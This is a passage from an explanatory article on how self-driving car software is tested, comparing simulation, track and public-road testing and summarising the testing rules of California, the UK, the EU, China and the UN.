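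DeKort predicted that the industry's methods would needlessly kill thousands of people. So far they have killed far fewer. From July 2021 to December 2024, the insurance institute's researchers found only 736 public-road crashes of any severity involving an ADS in the United States, and most were trivial. DeKort could reply that the toll is low partly because developers now rely so heavily on simulation, as he recommended.

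Stefano Longo, a Cranfield University lecturer who worked on the research behind HumanDrive, told Evans that he was not sure DeKort was doing anything different from him. Longo's team was also turning to simulation because real situations are infinite. He agreed that sudden handovers are unsafe and said that a driver ideally needs a few miles' notice, not a few seconds. DeKort wanted simulations based on real-world data, and neither man proposed giving up roads or simulators.

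They disagreed about what a company should have to show before its software controls a car among the public. DeKort is right about situations that developers already know about. Uber did not need a public road to find out whether its software could handle someone crossing away from a crosswalk. His argument is weaker for behaviour that depends on the car, because even a perfect model of tyres and sensors cannot show whether pedestrians will grow bolder around a car with an empty driver's seat. Finding that out requires observing real people, although recruited participants and hidden-driver studies can supply some of those observations first.

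### What the rules require

Most current rules already put some form of controlled testing before or alongside testing on the road.

| Rules | Tests they call for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Controlled conditions, then 50,000 miles with a test driver and 50,000 without | Approved in April 2026, with some duties phased in later |
| United Kingdom | Road trials with a driver or operator ready to take control | Separate law for authorising self-driving cars passed in 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
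| European Union | Track and road tests before approval of a fully automated vehicle, with simulation as supporting evidence | Adopted in 2022; national laws govern trials of prototypes |
| China | Closed-course tests, then supervised road tests, then trial services | National trial rules issued in 2021; local authorities approve the tests |
| United Nations | Simulation, track tests and real-world trials to support a safety case | Adopted in June 2026 |

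California's rules are the most specific about mileage, and they now also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the department considerable discretion. The Teamsters union promised to challenge the rules in court, and some state and federal politicians promised to overturn them. In November 2026 the department was still using its powers over Waymo's freeway service.

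Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for authorising cars rather than a number of test miles. The government's safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman wanted a similar standard applied to the Santa Monica crash. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety operator from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

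The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of finished vehicle types. It lets manufacturers use simulation if they can show it is credible, and approval authorities check the vehicle on a track and on the road. China's 2021 rules, which three ministries issued jointly, are closer to California's in that a company has to pass each stage before moving to the next. The UN rules are the newest and could not take effect before the end of 2026, because countries have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation.

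None of the five appears to require tests with recruited participants who are free to act. Closed-course tests can satisfy the rules with dummies and staff who follow a script. The road tests then take place among members of the public, who act freely but have not consented. California, for example, requires 100,000 miles of testing on public roads but no testing with consenting participants.

California could fill part of this gap without much trouble, because companies that want to test without drivers must already train local police and firefighters to deal with their cars. Under the rules, this training is meant to teach the officers, but it could also test the cars. At the end of a session on a closed site, an officer could direct a car through a mock collision scene in whatever way seemed natural, or pull it over and walk away, while the company recorded what the car did.
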